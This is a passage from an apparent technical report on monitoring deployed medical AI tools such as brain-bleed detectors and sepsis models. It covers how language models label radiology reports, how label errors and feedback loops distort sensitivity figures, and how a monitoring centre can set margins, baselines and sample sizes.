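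The team concludes that a group of models is more reliable than one model, but its evidence is weak. It compared them by how closely their labels matched the tool's output, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The nine-model vote scored 0.57 and GPT-4o alone scored 0.52. But labels can match the tool more closely without being more accurate, since both may make the same mistakes. Compared with the radiologists' reading, the vote of the eight open models scored only 0.29 and GPT-4o scored 0.56. That comparison is unfair to the vote, because the radiologists chose to review the cases in which the vote disagreed with the tool, and these contain most of the vote's mistakes. Settling the question would require a random sample of reports.

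In an earlier project by the same team, *Practical Use of LLMs to Adjudicate Radiology Reports*, Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues had five smaller models read the reports of 16,172 examinations. They compared the models' majority vote with manual review on a random sample of 390 reports. Agreement was 0.68, and it rose to 0.75 when they removed the two weakest models.

Other studies found that language models read reports much more accurately. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, studied 332,809 head CTs from 37 US practices and had radiologists review 200 cases. Every report that ChatGPT-4 Turbo classified as positive was positive, and 98.8% of those it classified as negative were negative. According to the Jefferson paper, all 200 cases came from scans that the bleed tool had flagged,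 so the review could not show how many bleeds the tool missed. It did show that radiologists working with the tool had a sensitivity of 93.6%. Even a language model that read every report correctly would therefore copy some of the radiologists' misses into the labels.

Takita, Walston and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports*, tested three models with three prompts each on 3,949 emergency reports from three Japanese institutions. Two radiologists had found bleeding in 856 of the reports. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 95–96% of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro 94–95% and GPT-4o 88–89%. The choice of prompt made little difference. With the standard prompt, about 8% of Gemini's positive labels were wrong, against 1% of Claude's. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but some of the phrases that caused errors, such as "possible"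 or "unchanged hemorrhage", are ambiguous for people too. The centre therefore has to decide in advance whether an old or a suspected bleed counts, and write that into the prompt.

One prompt can work at several hospitals. In *Cross-Institutional Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiology Diagnosis Extraction* (2025), six institutions ran the same script and language model on their own computers and compared the model's answers with labels from local investigators. The reports covered liver metastases, bleeding around the brain, pneumonia, neck fractures and the growth of brain tumours, with 100 reports for each. According to Klenske's coverage for the Radiological Society of North America, each institution collected 500 reports, which would make 3,000 in all. The prompt gave consistent results across institutions and diagnoses. This is encouraging for federated monitoring because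 no report had to leave its hospital.

None of these studies justifies comparing one hospital's published figure with another's. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) also used language-model labels and measured a brain-bleed tool's sensitivity at 92.2%, close to the 93.6% in its FDA clearance. Sensitivity was lower in outpatients, at 87.4%. At Jefferson, overall sensitivity was about 50%. The difference may come from the tools, the patients or the labels, and we can't tell which from the published percentages.

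### What label errors do to the results

A small share of wrong labels can greatly distort the results for a rare condition. The CT tool from earlier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Suppose it processes 1,000 scans, of which 100 show bleeding, and the labels have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, with errors independent of the tool's.

| | Label says bleeding | Label says no bleeding |
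|---|---|---|
| 100 scans with bleeding | 95 | 5 |
| 900 scans without bleeding | 18 | 882 |
| Total | 113 | 887 |

The tool flags 90% of the 95 real bleeds and 5% of the 18 false ones, or 86.4 scans on average. The centre divides this by all 113 and gets a sensitivity of 76.5% instead of 90%. It counts 26.6 misses, but 17.1 of them are scans with no bleeding, which the tool was right not to flag. Specificity hardly changes, at 94.5%, because only five bleeds are mislabelled as negative, compared with 882 correctly labelled negatives.

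If q is the share of positive labels that are correct, here 95 of 113 or 84%, then:

apparent sensitivity = q × true sensitivity + (1 − q) × (1 − true specificity)

As long as q and the specificity stay the same, the apparent sensitivity rises and falls with the true sensitivity. If the tool's true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the apparent figure falls from 76.5% to 68.1%, a slightly smaller decline but still a visible one. A steady label error therefore distorts a trend less than it distorts a comparison with the manufacturer's advertised figures.

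The trouble starts when q changes.

| What changes | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% |
| Tool's true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% | 68.1% |
| Labels' specificity falls from 98% to 96% | 66.6% |
| Share of scans with bleeding falls from 10% to 5% | 65.7% |

A slightly worse prompt, or a month with fewer bleeds and no change in the tool, can thus look more alarming than a tool whose misses have doubled.

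Replacing the language model can have the same effect. Takita and colleagues' results imply a specificity of about 99.7% for Claude's labels and 97.7% for Gemini's, both with the standard prompt. If the centre in this example switched from Claude's labels one month to Gemini's the next, the tool's apparent sensitivity would drop from about 88% to about 75%, even though both language models would have recognised nearly the same share of the real bleeds.

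The centre should keep to one version of the language model and one prompt, and record both with every label. It should also keep a few hundred reports that experts have already classified and run the language model on them every month. If its classifications change, the labels have drifted. When the supplier retires a model, the centre should run the old and new versions on the same reports before switching, and recalculate the baseline with the new version.

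The calculation also assumes that the labels and the tool make unrelated mistakes, but both are more likely to miss a faint bleed. Suppose the labels contain no false bleeds but leave out five real ones, and the tool missed the same five. The centre would then count 90 flags for 95 labelled bleeds and calculate a sensitivity of 94.7%, when the true figure is 90%. Only a better source of labels can reveal these shared mistakes. A stronger language model is unlikely to solve this by reading the reports more closely. Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two models in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, and both failed to find important errors in radiology reports.

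### When the tool influences its own labels

The label errors discussed so far have causes unrelated to the tool. But the tool is meant to influence clinicians, and clinicians produce the labels, so the tool can affect the labels too. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) call an algorithm's effect on the data later used to evaluate it "performativity".

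The simplest case is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. In the Jefferson study, radiologists could see the tool's result while they dictated their reports, which the team lists as a limitation. Suppose radiologists overlook 5% of the bleeds that a tool flags but half of those it misses, because an unflagged scan reassures them. With 100 bleeds and a true sensitivity of 90%, the reports would mention 85.5 flagged bleeds and five unflagged ones, so the tool's apparent sensitivity would be 94.5%.

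Suppose that the tool's sensitivity falls to 80% while the radiologists trust it more and overlook three quarters of the bleeds it misses. The reports would mention 76 flagged bleeds and five unflagged ones, so the sensitivity calculated from them would be 93.8%. The tool would be missing twice as many bleeds as before, putting patients in more danger, but the monitoring chart would barely change. Rising agreement between a tool and its users may mean that the tool has improved or that the users have stopped checking it.

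Selective testing can distort the figures even more. If a flag leads to a biopsy and the absence of a flag usually does not, most of the tool's misses never get a label. For example, a cancer tool with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95% might be used on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have cancer. It would flag 70 patients with cancer and 45 without. If all 115 flagged patients have a biopsy but only one in ten of the others does, the biopsies would find the 70 flagged cancers and about three of the 30 that the tool missed, so its sensitivity would appear to be 96%.

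If the hospital had chosen the unflagged patients at random, the centre could correct this by counting each of them ten times, turning the three cancers back into 30. But doctors usually choose patients who look ill or have worrying symptoms. Unless the centre knows how that choice affected the chance of finding cancer, it cannot give these patients the right weight.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

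When a tool predicts a future event, treatment that prevents the event can also make a correct prediction look false. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths in hospital. If antibiotics prevent a patient's septic shock, the record shows a warning and no shock. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out more generally that developers derive a model's predictions from patients who did not receive the treatment that the model now prompts.

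Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate under usual care. A model flags 80 of them and 90 other patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 47%. Staff treat everyone who is flagged, and the treatment prevents half of the expected events, so 40 flagged and 20 unflagged patients deteriorate. Sensitivity then appears to be 67% and positive predictive value 24%. If staff later improve the treatment so that it prevents three quarters of the events, the apparent sensitivity drops to 50%. A hospital that trusted these figures might switch off the model even though its alerts were helping staff prevent more events.

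*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) demonstrated the effect by adding simulated treatments to data from a published model. The more often clinicians acted on a warning and the better the treatment worked, the worse the unchanged model appeared. In further simulations, when the share of treated patients rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value and measured positive predictive value by about 65%.

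They correct the figures by adding the prevented events back:

corrected sensitivity = 1 − events in unflagged patients ÷ (observed events + prevented events)

In the example this is 1 − 20 ÷ (60 + 40), or 80%, which is the true figure. Nobody can observe the 40 prevented events, so the centre has to estimate them from the number of extra patients treated because of the model and the treatment's average effect on their risk. Here, 170 extra patients and an average risk reduction of 23.5 percentage points give 40 events.

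This method tracked the true performance closely in all four situations that Ansari and colleagues simulated, but it depends heavily on the estimated treatment effect. The centre would calculate a sensitivity of 75% if it estimated that treatment had prevented 20 events, and 86% if it estimated 80. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its warnings. If nurses checked unflagged patients less often than before, some of those patients would deteriorate because of the model, and the correction would not account for this.

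### Keeping the labels independent

The best remedy depends on what the tool does. For images, the centre can ask experts who have not seen the tool's output to read a random sample of scans. This works because a scan looks the same a month later. These readings remove automation bias, and they find missed bleeds as long as the sample includes scans the tool didn't flag. This method doesn't help with a sepsis prediction, because no expert can see what would have happened without the antibiotics.

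A cheaper option is to have radiologists record a finding before they see the tool's output. They can still change the report afterwards, so the patient keeps most of the tool's benefit, and the centre gets an independent label within minutes. Radiologists who resist a verification button will probably resist this too, so it is more realistic for one scan in 20 than for every scan. It also doesn't suit tools that move urgent scans up the reading list, because a scan's position shows what the tool found.

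Hospitals can also withhold the output completely for randomly chosen patients. This produces clean labels for both imaging and prediction tools, but some patients lose the tool's help. Suppose radiologists find 95% of bleeds with the tool and 92% without it. If 50 sites that together see 500 bleeds a month withheld the output for 5% of scans, the centre would get clean labels for 300 bleeds a year, and radiologists would miss about nine more bleeds than they would with the tool. Ansari and colleagues object to withholding the output once clinicians rely on a tool and its use is standard care. Their objection is strong when a tool clearly helps, but much weaker when nobody knows whether it does. It does not apply before launch, when a hospital can run the tool silently and collect a clean baseline.

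Randomising is not always worthwhile, even on statistical grounds. In their simulation of a model for unplanned readmissions, Feng and colleagues compared two kinds of data. In one, doctors chose freely whether to arrange a follow-up appointment, and in the other, appointments were assigned partly at random. The partly random data led to faster detection when the risk changed for patients with an appointment, but to slower detection when it changed for those without. The uncorrected method was the fastest of all when everyone's risk changed, largely because the treatment had already made the model look bad, but it was one of the slowest in other situations.

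The method they favoured needs no randomisation. It compares predicted and actual risk among patients who had similar scores and the same treatment, and checks whether the predictions have become overconfident. But it assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's decision and the outcome. If doctors gave appointments to patients who seemed confused without recording the confusion, the comparison would be biased, and no one could detect the bias from the data.

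Another approach is to monitor only patients who did not receive the extra treatment, since the model's warnings did not change their outcomes. Feng and colleagues showed that this can work if the monitoring compares patients with the same predicted risk, and if any bias in who goes untreated stays constant over time. They tried it on the records of 2,434 surgical patients, with a model that predicts nausea after an operation. They counted patients who got at least two anti-nausea drugs as having received the extra treatment, and monitored the rest. The alarm came in late 2020, and from the chart, the change appeared to have begun that May. The anaesthetists had changed how they gave these drugs, and the pandemic had changed who had surgery, so the alarm did not identify a cause.

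This approach becomes weaker as clinicians trust the model more. If they treat nearly everyone with a high score, few untreated patients are left to test those scores on. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, strong trust greatly delayed detection of changes that mainly affected high-risk patients, but made little difference when low-risk patients changed as much. A centre that monitors a successful prediction model should therefore report treatment rates beside the accuracy figures. If apparent accuracy falls while treatment rises, better care may be the reason.

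### A working audit in India

An audit of Google's tool for diabetic eye disease shows that sampled adjudication can work across many sites for years. Aravind Eye Hospitals used the tool, called ARDA, to screen more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu, India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports the audit, which covered 4,537 photographs, each from a different patient, taken at 45 sites between January 2019 and July 2023.

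About once a quarter, the team drew a random sample of roughly 400 photographs from all the sites using the tool, and the study used the ones from Aravind. Three ophthalmologists from a pool of 20 in the United States graded each photograph and tried to resolve any disagreements. Their labels did not depend on the local clinic's decisions, and the sample included patients the tool had classified as healthy. The article does not state whether the graders could see the tool's output. Anyone copying the design should hide it from them.

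The graders found severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages most likely to cause blindness, in 146 patients. The tool's sensitivity for these stages was 97.0% (95% confidence interval 92.6% to 99.2%) and its specificity was 96.4%. It graded four of the 146 patients as having only moderate disease, but moderate disease also led to a referral, so all 146 went on to an eye clinic. The article gives the rate of clinically important misses as 0%, but with 146 patients, a true rate of up to about 2% is also compatible with this result.

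For a wider group of 398 patients that also included those with swelling or deposits near the centre of the retina, sensitivity was 95.9%, specificity 94.9% and the rate of missed referrals 3.7%.

These accuracy figures exclude two groups of difficult photographs. The first is photographs that were too poor to grade. The tool rejected 20.9% of all photographs for retinopathy grading, while the experts rejected only 13.1%. Among patients over 60, the tool rejected almost a third. Patients whose photographs were rejected still got a referral, but many had to make a trip that a better photograph might have spared them. The second group is photographs on which the three graders could not agree. These were probably the hardest to grade, so the published figures may overstate how accurate the tool is in everyday use.

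The audit is better at checking the product than at catching a sudden fault. The 146 severe cases work out to about eight per quarter, or about three per site over the whole period. With so few cases, one bad quarter or one bad camera would be very hard to detect, and the main results combine all the quarters. Larger samples would help but cost more. The manufacturer's employees also took part in the study, so an independent operator would add credibility. Even so, Brant and colleagues describe the audit as the first large published check of an approved eye AI in routine use, and other manufacturers could copy most of it.

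Sampling will become essential where no clinician reads the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses tools that would report healthy X-rays on their own. UK rules currently require a human to sign off each report, but one such product already has European approval. Without a radiologist's report there is no surrogate label, so Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the AI classified as normal. Adverse event reports would be a poor substitute because few people file them.

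### Labels for summaries and other free text

A patient's record has no single correct summary to compare an AI's summary with. The centre therefore has to break the assessment into questions a reviewer can answer, such as whether each statement in the summary agrees with the record and whether the summary leaves out anything important.

A summary's accuracy and completeness can differ widely. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* describes a system that summarises patient records for radiologists. With OpenAI's o3-mini, its summaries scored 97.3% for accuracy but only 66.7% for completeness. With GPT-5-mini, they scored 97.9% and 95.5%. A centre that checked only for false statements would have rated the two models almost equally, although o3-mini's summaries left out a third of what they should have contained.

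To measure completeness, a clinician should list the essential facts from the record before reading the summary, because someone who reads a fluent summary first may not notice what is missing. The reviewer should also grade errors by the harm they could do. A summary with 19 correct statements out of 20 is 95% accurate, but it could kill the patient if the remaining statement wrongly says she has no allergies.

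Clinicians' edits to a draft are too ambiguous to serve as labels on their own. An unedited draft may be perfect, or the clinician may have been too busy to read it, and many edits concern style. But software can record edits automatically, and they are useful for choosing drafts to review. A sudden change in how often clinicians edit also deserves attention.

Blinded comparison is more reliable. Del Gaizo (2026) reports a study of 200 cancer CT reports in which ten clinicians assessed the radiologist's original conclusion and versions by two AI models without knowing which was which. Four of the ten were the radiologists who had written the originals, so they may have recognised their own wording. A monitoring centre should choose reviewers who did not treat the patient or write the report.

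Language models can help by checking every statement in a summary against the record, which no hospital could afford to have clinicians do for each summary. The centre should treat the results like any other surrogate label, keeping the model and prompt fixed and having clinicians adjudicate a random sample. That sample must include summaries in which the model found no errors, because nobody would otherwise check them.

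## Setting the lowest acceptable performance and the number of labels

Once the centre has labels it can trust, it needs a written rule for when a result is bad enough to raise an alarm. The rule should name the measure, the patients, the baseline, the margin and the time window. The centre should write it before seeing any results, because people can usually find a reason not to count a bad month.

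In late 2025 the FDA was still asking how people define degradation, how they weight different measures, over what period they judge performance and what triggers a closer look (*Request For Public Comment*, 2025). It proposed no limits. ARPA-H sets none for PRECISE-AI either, but it requires every tool to have a well-established baseline.

### A written rule in Moscow

*Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes the requirements that a Moscow city centre set for Celsus Mammography, a breast cancer tool in use at 112 sites. Before launch, the tool needed an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.81, the lower end of the confidence interval for radiologists, on a test set of 100 mammograms. No measure could be more than 10% below the developer's claim. After launch, the tool could fail to produce a result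 for at most 10% of exams a month, and the same limit applied to results based on only some of an exam's four images.

The first version scored 0.73 and failed. Its sensitivity was 62% against a claimed 72%, a relative fall of 14%, so it also failed the second limit. If "10%" had meant percentage points instead of a relative fall, the same sensitivity would have just passed, so a written rule has to specify which one applies.

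Only 50 of the 100 test mammograms showed disease, so the next version's sensitivity of 68% means it found 34 cases instead of 31. The 95% confidence interval for 34 out of 50 runs from about 54% to 79%. A test set of this size is large enough to detect a very poor tool but too small to detect a modest decline.

After launch, an expert reviewed 20 randomly chosen exams a month, and later 80. The tool processed about 35,000 a month in 2022. Over 22 months the sample contained 47 exams with suspected or known cancer, about two a month. The centre sensibly set no pass mark for this review. The expert's scores dipped in months 15 and 16, which Vasilev and colleagues attribute to a change of reviewer. But the developer also installed a new version in month 15, so it's impossible to tell from the scores alone which change caused the dip. Having both reviewers score the same exams for a month would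 have helped.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

The centre has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately, but the same fall in each rarely does the same harm. Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, recommend comparing the harms through net benefit:

net benefit = true positives ÷ N − (false positives ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

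Here N is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer treats a delayed diagnosis as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

The F1 score, a common measure in machine learning, does not take this judgement into account because it always gives sensitivity and positive predictive value equal weight. Assel and Vickers show this with an example in which 20% of patients have cancer. A test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a higher F1 score than one with 99% sensitivity and 47% specificity. Among 10,000 patients, the first test would miss 800 cancers and the second would miss 20. The second test would also cause 3,440 more unnecessary biopsies, or between four and five for each extra cancer found, a ratio the doctor in the example would accept.

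Suppose clinicians would accept 19 false alarms from the CT tool to catch one more bleed, so p is 5%. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, net benefit is then equivalent to finding 87.6 bleeds with no false alarms. It drops to 77.6 if sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, but only to 87.2 if specificity falls from 95% to 94%. Concordance, though, falls by almost the same amount in both cases.

The centre can use the same weights to set its margins:

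equally harmful fall in specificity = fall in sensitivity × (sick ÷ healthy patients) × (1 − p) ÷ p

At 10% prevalence, a five-point fall in sensitivity does as much harm as a fall of nearly 11 points in specificity. At 1% prevalence, it does only as much harm as a fall of slightly less than one point in specificity, because there are 99 healthy patients for every sick one. A screening tool may therefore need a tight limit on specificity even when a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

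The harm from a miss also depends on how the hospital uses the tool, so the same product may need different limits in two hospitals. If the tool only moves urgent scans up the reading list, a radiologist still reads every scan and a miss mainly causes delay. If it reports healthy X-rays on its own, a miss can leave a disease undiagnosed. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which tools tuned for this second use had sensitivities above 99% but specificities between 28% and 67%.

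### Why positive predictive value makes a poor limit

Positive predictive value is a convenient limit because the centre can calculate it from flagged scans alone, but it changes with disease frequency. Among the 682 injured patients in *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool*, 38.4% of those with major trauma had a brain bleed, compared with 9.6% of those with minor trauma. A tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity would have a positive predictive value of 92% in the first group and 66% in the second. If a hospital started scanning more minor injuries, the tool's positive predictive value would fall even if the tool itself had not changed.

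Net benefit also changes with prevalence. If the share of scans with bleeding halved to 5%, the CT tool's net benefit would drop from 87.6 to 42.5, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. The centre should therefore choose the margins based on the clinical harm of errors, and monitor sensitivity and specificity against them. Sites still need the positive predictive value so their staff know how often a flag will be right.

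### Choosing the baseline

The regulatory study is the easiest baseline to obtain, and it reports the performance the buyer was promised. For example, the FDA (2025) cleared Scaida BrainCT-ICH, a tool for detecting brain bleeds, after its manufacturer tested it on 294 scans from three US institutions. Sensitivity was 86.7% (95% confidence interval 81.1% to 90.8%) and specificity was 88.7%. For the study to succeed, the lower end of the confidence interval for each measure had to exceed 80%.

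These figures are imprecise enough that a hospital measuring a sensitivity of 82% could not conclude that the tool was doing worse than in the study. Bleeds also appeared in 63.9% of the study's scans, far more than in ordinary practice. The study's results imply a positive predictive value of 93%, which would fall to 46% at a prevalence of 10%.

Even sensitivity can differ between sites because their patients differ. In *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues (2025) pooled published results and found that commercial tools detected 94.8% of bleeds within the brain tissue but 83.5% of subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and the skull. A site with equal numbers of the two should expect a sensitivity of about 89%, while a site where four fifths of the bleeds are subdural should expect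 about 86%.

A change of equipment can also affect a tool's results. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that a change in the type of mammography machine doubled the share of women the tool would have recalled. The tool's threshold had been tuned on data eight years older than the data in the prospective test.

A local acceptance test avoids most of these problems. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals validate a tool on representative local data before using it, and adjust its threshold if necessary. If the tool runs silently during the test, it can't influence the labels. However, a single site collects few cases. A site with 20 bleeds a month would collect 60 in three months, and if the tool found 54 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 80% to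 95%. Sites with the same tool should therefore pool their acceptance tests.

A baseline from the first months of use requires nothing extra, but it is the weakest kind. Staff are still learning, data connections may be faulty and the tool is already influencing the reports. *Validation is not enough* therefore treats the first six months after launch as a separate phase, and repeats its analysis with three and nine months because the cut-off is arbitrary. Compared with this early baseline, a tool that was poor from the start would also look normal.

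The centre should keep whichever baseline it chooses until someone deliberately changes the tool, its threshold or the source of the labels. If it compared each quarter only with the one before, a tool's performance could fall by one percentage point a quarter, or 12 points in three years, without breaching a two-point limit.

### A fall from baseline and a fixed floor

A test for a fall from baseline can't establish whether a tool is good enough, because the baseline may have been well above the acceptable minimum or already below it. Dolin and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks whether current performance is below a fixed minimum. Suppose the margin is five percentage points, the minimum is 80%, and the centre has labels for 400 recent bleeds for each of two tools.

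| | Baseline sensitivity | Sensitivity now | Fallen by more than 5 points? | Below 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 95% | 85% (340 of 400) | Yes | No |
| Tool B | 76% | 75% (300 of 400) | No | Yes |

All four answers are statistically clear if the baselines are accurate. Tool A's performance has dropped, and the centre should find out why before it gets worse, but hospitals can probably keep using the tool in the meantime. Tool B has barely changed and should not have been accepted in the first place, so looking for a recent fault would waste an investigator's time.

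The centre also has to decide whether to require proof that a tool is adequate or proof that it is inadequate. Dolin and colleagues' floor test assumes that the tool is adequate until the data show otherwise, while the Scaida study had to show that the tool was above 80%. If a site has 50 bleeds and the tool finds 40, the confidence interval runs from 67% to 89%, so the data don't show whether the tool is above or below 80%. It is reasonable to require proof of adequacy before launch and proof of failure before an alarm. But the centre should report such a result as "not enough data" and limit how long a tool may keep that status.

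### How many positive cases the centre needs

To detect a fall in sensitivity from p₀ to p₁, the centre needs roughly this many patients with the disease:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₀ − p₁)]²

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and 0.842 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the calculation is (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1, or about 8.3, and its square is about 69.

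| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Positive cases needed | One site with 20 a month | 20 such sites pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69 | 3.5 months | 5 days |
| 85% | 253 | 12.6 months | 19 days |

Halving the size of the fall nearly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. The pooled times assume that the fault affects all 20 sites and that labels arrive immediately. Specificity is easier to monitor because healthy patients are more common. If 10% of scans show bleeding, the single site has 180 scans a month without bleeding. It needs only 150 of these to detect a fall in specificity from 95% to 90%.

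The numbers in the table are minimums, and several things increase them:

- **An uncertain baseline.** The formula treats 90% as known exactly. If the centre estimates the baseline from an equally large sample, it needs 157 positive cases in each period instead of 69.
- **Wrong labels.** With the imperfect labels from the earlier example, the tool's apparent sensitivity falls from 76.5% to 68.1% when its true sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. Detecting this takes about 169 labelled positives.
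- **A margin.** The formula detects any fall at all. If the rule tolerates a fall of five points, the test has to show that sensitivity is below 85%, and detecting a true sensitivity of 80% then takes 342 cases.

The margin should be smaller than the fall that the centre most wants to catch. If the margin were ten points, a tool whose sensitivity had fallen from 90% to exactly 80% would trigger an alarm only 5% of the time, however many cases the centre collected.

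A similar problem arises when a study has to prove that a tool performs above a minimum. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program* calculated that 68 early stomach cancers would put the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity above 75% if the tool found the expected 85%. But a tool with a true sensitivity of 85% would find less than 85% of the cancers in nearly half of such samples, and would then fail. The team planned for 136 cancers, which raises the chance of success to about 80%.

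The formula is also inexact for small samples, because misses come in whole numbers. With 69 bleeds, no alarm threshold gives exactly a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. An alarm at 11 misses has a false alarm rate of 8% and a power of 84%, and an alarm at 12 misses has 4% and 75%.

A complete rule for the 20 sites might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Measure | Sensitivity, counting failed runs as misses |
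| Patients | All adults who have an emergency head CT |
| Baseline | 90%, from the sites' pooled silent runs |
| Margin and floor | A fall of 5 percentage points; 80% |
| Window | One month, with about 400 bleeds |
| Alarm for a fall | 72 or more misses in 400 bleeds |
| Alarm for the floor | 94 or more misses in 400 bleeds |

If sensitivity fell to 80%, the first alarm would go off in about 85% of months. If it fell only to 85%, the lowest acceptable level, the alarm would go off in about 5% of months. Repeating the test every month adds false alarms over time, so the centre has to allow for that. A single site could not use this rule, because it would need 17 months to collect 342 bleeds.

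A longer window contains more cases but dilutes the effect of a recent fault. For example, if a fault cut sensitivity from 90% to 80% at the start of the third month of a three-month window, the average would be 87%, which might not raise an alarm.

### Auditing for rare diseases

When a disease is rare and no clinician routinely checks the unflagged exams, even a large audit of those exams may find almost none of the cases the tool missed. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity reads 10,000 exams, and 1% of the patients have the disease. It finds 90 of the 100 cases, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms, which leaves 9,415 unflagged exams. If experts review a random 500 of these, they will find about half a missed case on average (500 × 10 ÷ 9,415).

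In 58% of such audits they would find no missed cases. If the tool's sensitivity fell to 80%, doubling the misses, they would still find none in about a third of audits. Each missed case they find represents about 19 among all the unflagged exams, so they would estimate the sensitivity at 100% if they found none, 83% if they found one and 70% if they found two.

The centre can find more missed cases by reviewing more of the exams that are likely to contain them, such as those that scored just below the tool's threshold. Suppose the 915 highest-scoring unflagged exams contain nine of the ten missed cases, and the other 8,500 contain one. If experts review 250 exams from each group, they will find 2.5 missed cases on average, compared with half a case if they review 500 unflagged exams chosen at random.

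The centre can't use this count directly, because the review covered 27% of the first group and only 3% of the second. It corrects for this by weighting each missed case by one divided by its chance of selection. A miss from the first group counts as 915 ÷ 250, or 3.66 cases, and a miss from the second counts as 8,500 ÷ 250, or 34. On average the corrected total equals the true number, ten. Its standard error is about 7.5 cases, compared with 13 for the random audit. A random audit would need about 1,400 exams to match it. An error of 7.5 is still large for an estimate of ten, so the centre would have to combine several audits.

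Concentrating too heavily on suspicious exams cancels the benefit. If experts reviewed 450 exams from the first group and 50 from the second, they would find more missed cases, about 4.4 on average. But each miss from the second group would count as 170 misses, and the estimate would be no more precise than one from a random sample.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this kind of sampling on six datasets, most of them not medical. The method divides the cases into groups and, within each group, samples more heavily from those where an error seems likely. For a model that misread 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. On a small breast cancer dataset, the full method was 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, but sampling likely errors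 more heavily without forming groups was no better than random. On another dataset, forming groups made the results worse. A centre should try its sampling plan on old, fully labelled data before relying on it.

Every exam must also have some chance of selection, and the centre must record that chance. If experts never reviewed the lowest-scoring exams, they would not notice if a scanner upgrade caused the tool to give obvious bleeds very low scores, and no correction could account for the exams left out.

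### Subgroups

A fault may affect only one scanner model or one group of patients, and a centre can find such faults long before a single site could. Suppose one scanner model produces 10% of the scans at each of the 20 sites, and the tool's sensitivity on those scans drops from 90% to 60%. Overall sensitivity falls only to 87%, and the centre would need about 670 bleeds, or seven weeks of pooled data, to detect that change. If it tested the scanner model separately, it would need only about ten bleeds scanned on that model. The 20 sites together would see that many in about a week, but a single site would need five months.

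*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* gives a real example of such a difference. With one threshold for all machines, a breast cancer tool flagged 23.5% of exams from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and 12 of those 16 were on Philips machines. The article describes the reduction in detection on Philips machines as not statistically significant. However, its detection rates imply that only about 33 of the 115 cancers were on Philips machines, so the tool missed roughly 36% of the cancers there and 5% elsewhere. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Comparing the share of known cancers missed is a much more sensitive test than comparing cancers found per 1,000 women, because the rate per 1,000 also depends on how many women in each group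 happen to have cancer.

Pooling has limits too. This is how long it takes to collect the 69 positive cases needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% within a group:

| Group's share of all bleeds | One site | 20 sites pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 14 months | 3 weeks |
| 5% | Nearly 6 years | 3.5 months |
| 1% | 29 years | 17 months |

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. If the centre tested 20 independent groups at the 5% level, it would get at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Lowering the level to 0.25% per group solves this but raises the number of cases needed in each group from 69 to 139. The centre should therefore choose a short list of groups in advance, based on where a failure is plausible or would do the most harm. Dolin and colleagues also recommend setting a minimum group size on clinical grounds.

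For some groups, even national data may be too sparse. Epidural bleeds, which form between the skull and the brain's outer covering, are uncommon but can kill quickly. Alhasan and colleagues found only four studies that measured how well commercial tools detect them. The pooled sensitivity was 84.5%, with a confidence interval from 73% to 96%. A centre can't set a useful five-point margin around a baseline that uncertain. It should publish the number of cases and the interval, so that users don't take a lack of warnings as evidence that the tool is safe. It should also have an expert review every epidural bleed that the tool misses.

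## Testing for a decline over time

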